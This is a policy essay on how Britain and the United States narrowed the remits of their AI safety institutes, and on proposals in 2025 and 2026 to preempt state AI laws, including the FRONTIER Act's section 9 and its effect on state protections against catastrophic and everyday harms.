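The best evidence that institutions have shifted comes from Britain and the United States, which both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute originally covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also gave more attention to other present harms by adding a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, with the Home Office.

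In March 2025, new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside research partners removed references to AI fairness and AI safety. In June, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new remit that emphasised cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden dangers in foreign AI systems.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have written much of this remit into law. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the center would have set voluntary standards for AI security, including on tampering with models. It would also have supported tools for detecting synthetic content, which would help with deepfakes. The summary lists no task for the center concerning discrimination.

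Critics can fairly say that ministers and officials dropped the work on bias but kept the work on weapons when they narrowed these remits. But fear of catastrophe doesn't explain the choice very well. The Trump administration disliked work on bias in itself and was also cutting back on "safety". Britain made its change three days after joining the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, so diplomacy may have played a part.

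The practical loss was also fairly small. Neither institute could enforce discrimination law, and both might never have been created without the worry about extreme risks that led to the Bletchley summit. The American employment regulator's decision to close complaints based only on unequal effects was unrelated to catastrophic risk and probably harmed job applicants more.

### From a ten-year ban to a three-year one

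The claim about legal space is easier to check, because much of it depends on the wording of bills. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The moratorium offered no federal safety duties in return, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In November President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed that December.

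Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House would have let states enforce general child-protection laws.

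In April Anthropic announced Mythos, and Bullock describes a remarkable shift in Washington, where officials had dismissed AI's security risks for months. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and ordinary lawsuits could continue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the new audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

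The draft also covered harms short of catastrophe. It would have raised penalties for fraud committed with AI and required employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs. The FRONTIER Act dropped such provisions when it narrowed the preemption. People who wanted Congress to deal with everyday harms therefore faced a smaller threat to state law in July, but were also offered less federal protection.

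### The objection from 130 groups

Opposition came quickly. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 were Democrats and 98 were Republicans. Two days later more than 130 groups, including Public Citizen and several large unions, sent congressional leaders a letter, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). It listed harms the groups thought states would lose the power to address, including sexualised chatbot conversations with children, deepfakes of women and girls, and bias in hiring and medical care.

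The letter's main argument is that nobody can cleanly separate developing a model from using it. If a state bans chatbots from helping users build bioweapons, or lending models from rejecting people because of their race, the developer has to comply largely by changing how it trains the model. The developer could then claim that the state was regulating development. Even if the developer would lose, a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation.

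The point about litigation is persuasive. The groups are less persuasive when they list state laws on self-driving cars among those at risk. Arkansas, for example, requires a self-driving car to be able to cross a railway safely before it may operate. That is mainly a rule about putting a car on the road, which the draft let states regulate, although a carmaker could still have argued otherwise.

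Supporters of preemption had reasons other than protecting AI companies from safety rules. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued against SB 1047 that California should not decide how much risk from AI models the whole country accepts, since most Americans cannot vote there. They also doubted that states could recruit the necessary experts. They would let states regulate uses such as hiring, but admitted that any preemption of rules on models would likely restrict some rules on uses. Their argument is strongest when Congress replaces state rules with effective national ones, and states have good reason to object if the federal replacements are weak.

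The preemption drew objections from people who fear catastrophe as well as people who worry about everyday harms. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on superintelligence, signed the letter, and Bullock objected too.

### What section 9 would block

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft's block on state laws, because it covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it is aimed at laws such as the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. It has an exception for state governments' own use of AI, as well as the exceptions for general laws, deployers, users and minors, but it has no expiry date.

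| State law | June draft | July bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of California's SB 53 | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survive where they are stricter |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Blocked for three years | Survives | Survives |
| A duty on developers to test hiring models for bias | Probably blocked for three years | Survives | Survives |
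| Chatbot safeguards for children | Open to dispute | Survive | Survive |
| Negligence law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The entry for the training-data law under the June draft is based on Trahan's own office, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The law survives under the July bill because section 9 covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

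The clause on incident reporting is less carefully drafted. The U.S. House of Representatives' text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they relate to catastrophe, and gives a "material failure of a safety mitigation" as one example. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to report each time their safeguards failed and a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself. The exception for minors would protect the rule for a 15-year-old user but not for a 40-year-old. The state could argue that it was regulating the company as a deployer, or that the clause's heading refers only to "frontier AI". The state might well win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding the word "catastrophic".

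### A federal floor

Trahan's November revision would make section 9 a floor, so federal law would displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, who is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, also wants a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A federal floor would remove nearly all of the threat to state protections, but somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. Suppose a state required developers to report incidents within 24 hours, but only if someone had been injured, while federal law gave them 72 hours but also covered escapes that hurt nobody. Congress could let both laws apply, so that developers would have 24 hours if someone was injured and 72 hours otherwise. If a court had to compare the laws as a whole and choose one, either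 choice could easily make people less safe.

A floor also takes away most of what the industry wanted. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and a trade group that had accepted audits in exchange for one national rulebook would have little reason to keep supporting them. President Trump could also veto a bill that left the "patchwork" in place.

### States that passed both kinds of law

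State legislatures have had less trouble combining the two kinds of protection. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people sue if a violation injures them. He also signed a law strengthening remedies for pornographic deepfakes. SB 53 and SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The same autumn California's civil rights regulator brought in rules on automated hiring.

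Every state with a frontier-model law by late 2026 also had laws on everyday harms. New York's law on AI companions took effect a month before the governor signed the RAISE Act, and Illinois restricted AI therapy and discriminatory hiring software before it passed its frontier-model law.

These large states regulate technology a good deal, so they might have passed even more protections if they had never debated catastrophe. But it is hard to find a law that California failed to pass because of its attention to catastrophe. In October 2025 the governor vetoed two bills, one restricting children's access to companion chatbots and one on automated decisions about workers. He objected that both were too broad, and he did not suggest that SB 53 had made them unnecessary.

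Putting protections against catastrophe in the same bill as other protections can be riskier than separating them. When the White House opposed Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, its child protection plans died along with its safety plans. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), an unnamed White House official says the White House has never told a state that it can't enact child safety protections. The White House did not explain what it disliked about the bill, so Fiefia could not tell whether the child protection plans would have survived alone.

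### What caused the losses

By December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these preemption clauses, so the catastrophe bills had not yet reduced the states' power to regulate. The clearest loss of a state protection, in Colorado, had other causes. The state replaced its 2024 law on biased decision systems in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thought the change removed many important testing requirements. The EU likewise attributed the postponement of its high-risk duties to other causes, mainly late standards.

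The order of events also makes it harder to blame preemption on the focus on catastrophe. Supporters of preemption sought a ten-year ban on state rules in 2025, before Congress had a serious frontier safety bill to attach it to, because they wanted to spare companies a patchwork of such rules. After catastrophe entered the negotiations, Trahan narrowed the proposed preemption each time she revised her proposal. That doesn't prove that concern about catastrophe was the reason, because state legislators were also protesting and Democrats then won the elections.

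Concern about catastrophe could still help preemption pass. Preemption got one vote in the Senate when it came with nothing in return. A Democrat who would never have voted for that might accept some preemption to get audits and emergency powers, especially after Mythos. The June letter objected to this exchange and said Congress could pass the useful parts on their own merits. Supporters of preemption can also cite national security as a reason to exclude the states, as the White House did in March, even if the federal government imposes no duties of its own.

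In the next Congress, a law on catastrophic AI risk could pass while bills on civil rights and workers' protections fail. Republicans and Democrats disagree about those protections, but Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A civil rights bill would face the same opposition, and probably the same veto, without any focus on catastrophe, though critics would still see its failure as displacement. A stronger worry is that party leaders would treat one AI law as enough. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, calls it "only the first step" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, but nothing in the bill requires Congress to pass further laws.

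The damage from preemption depends mostly on how Congress words the clause. The June draft would have put a wide range of state laws at risk, including some on everyday harms, for the sake of a federal law on catastrophe. Section 9 would mainly void state laws on catastrophic risk. If the federal regulator then proved lax, protection against mass death would be weakened more than protection against biased hiring, because workers could still turn to state civil rights law.
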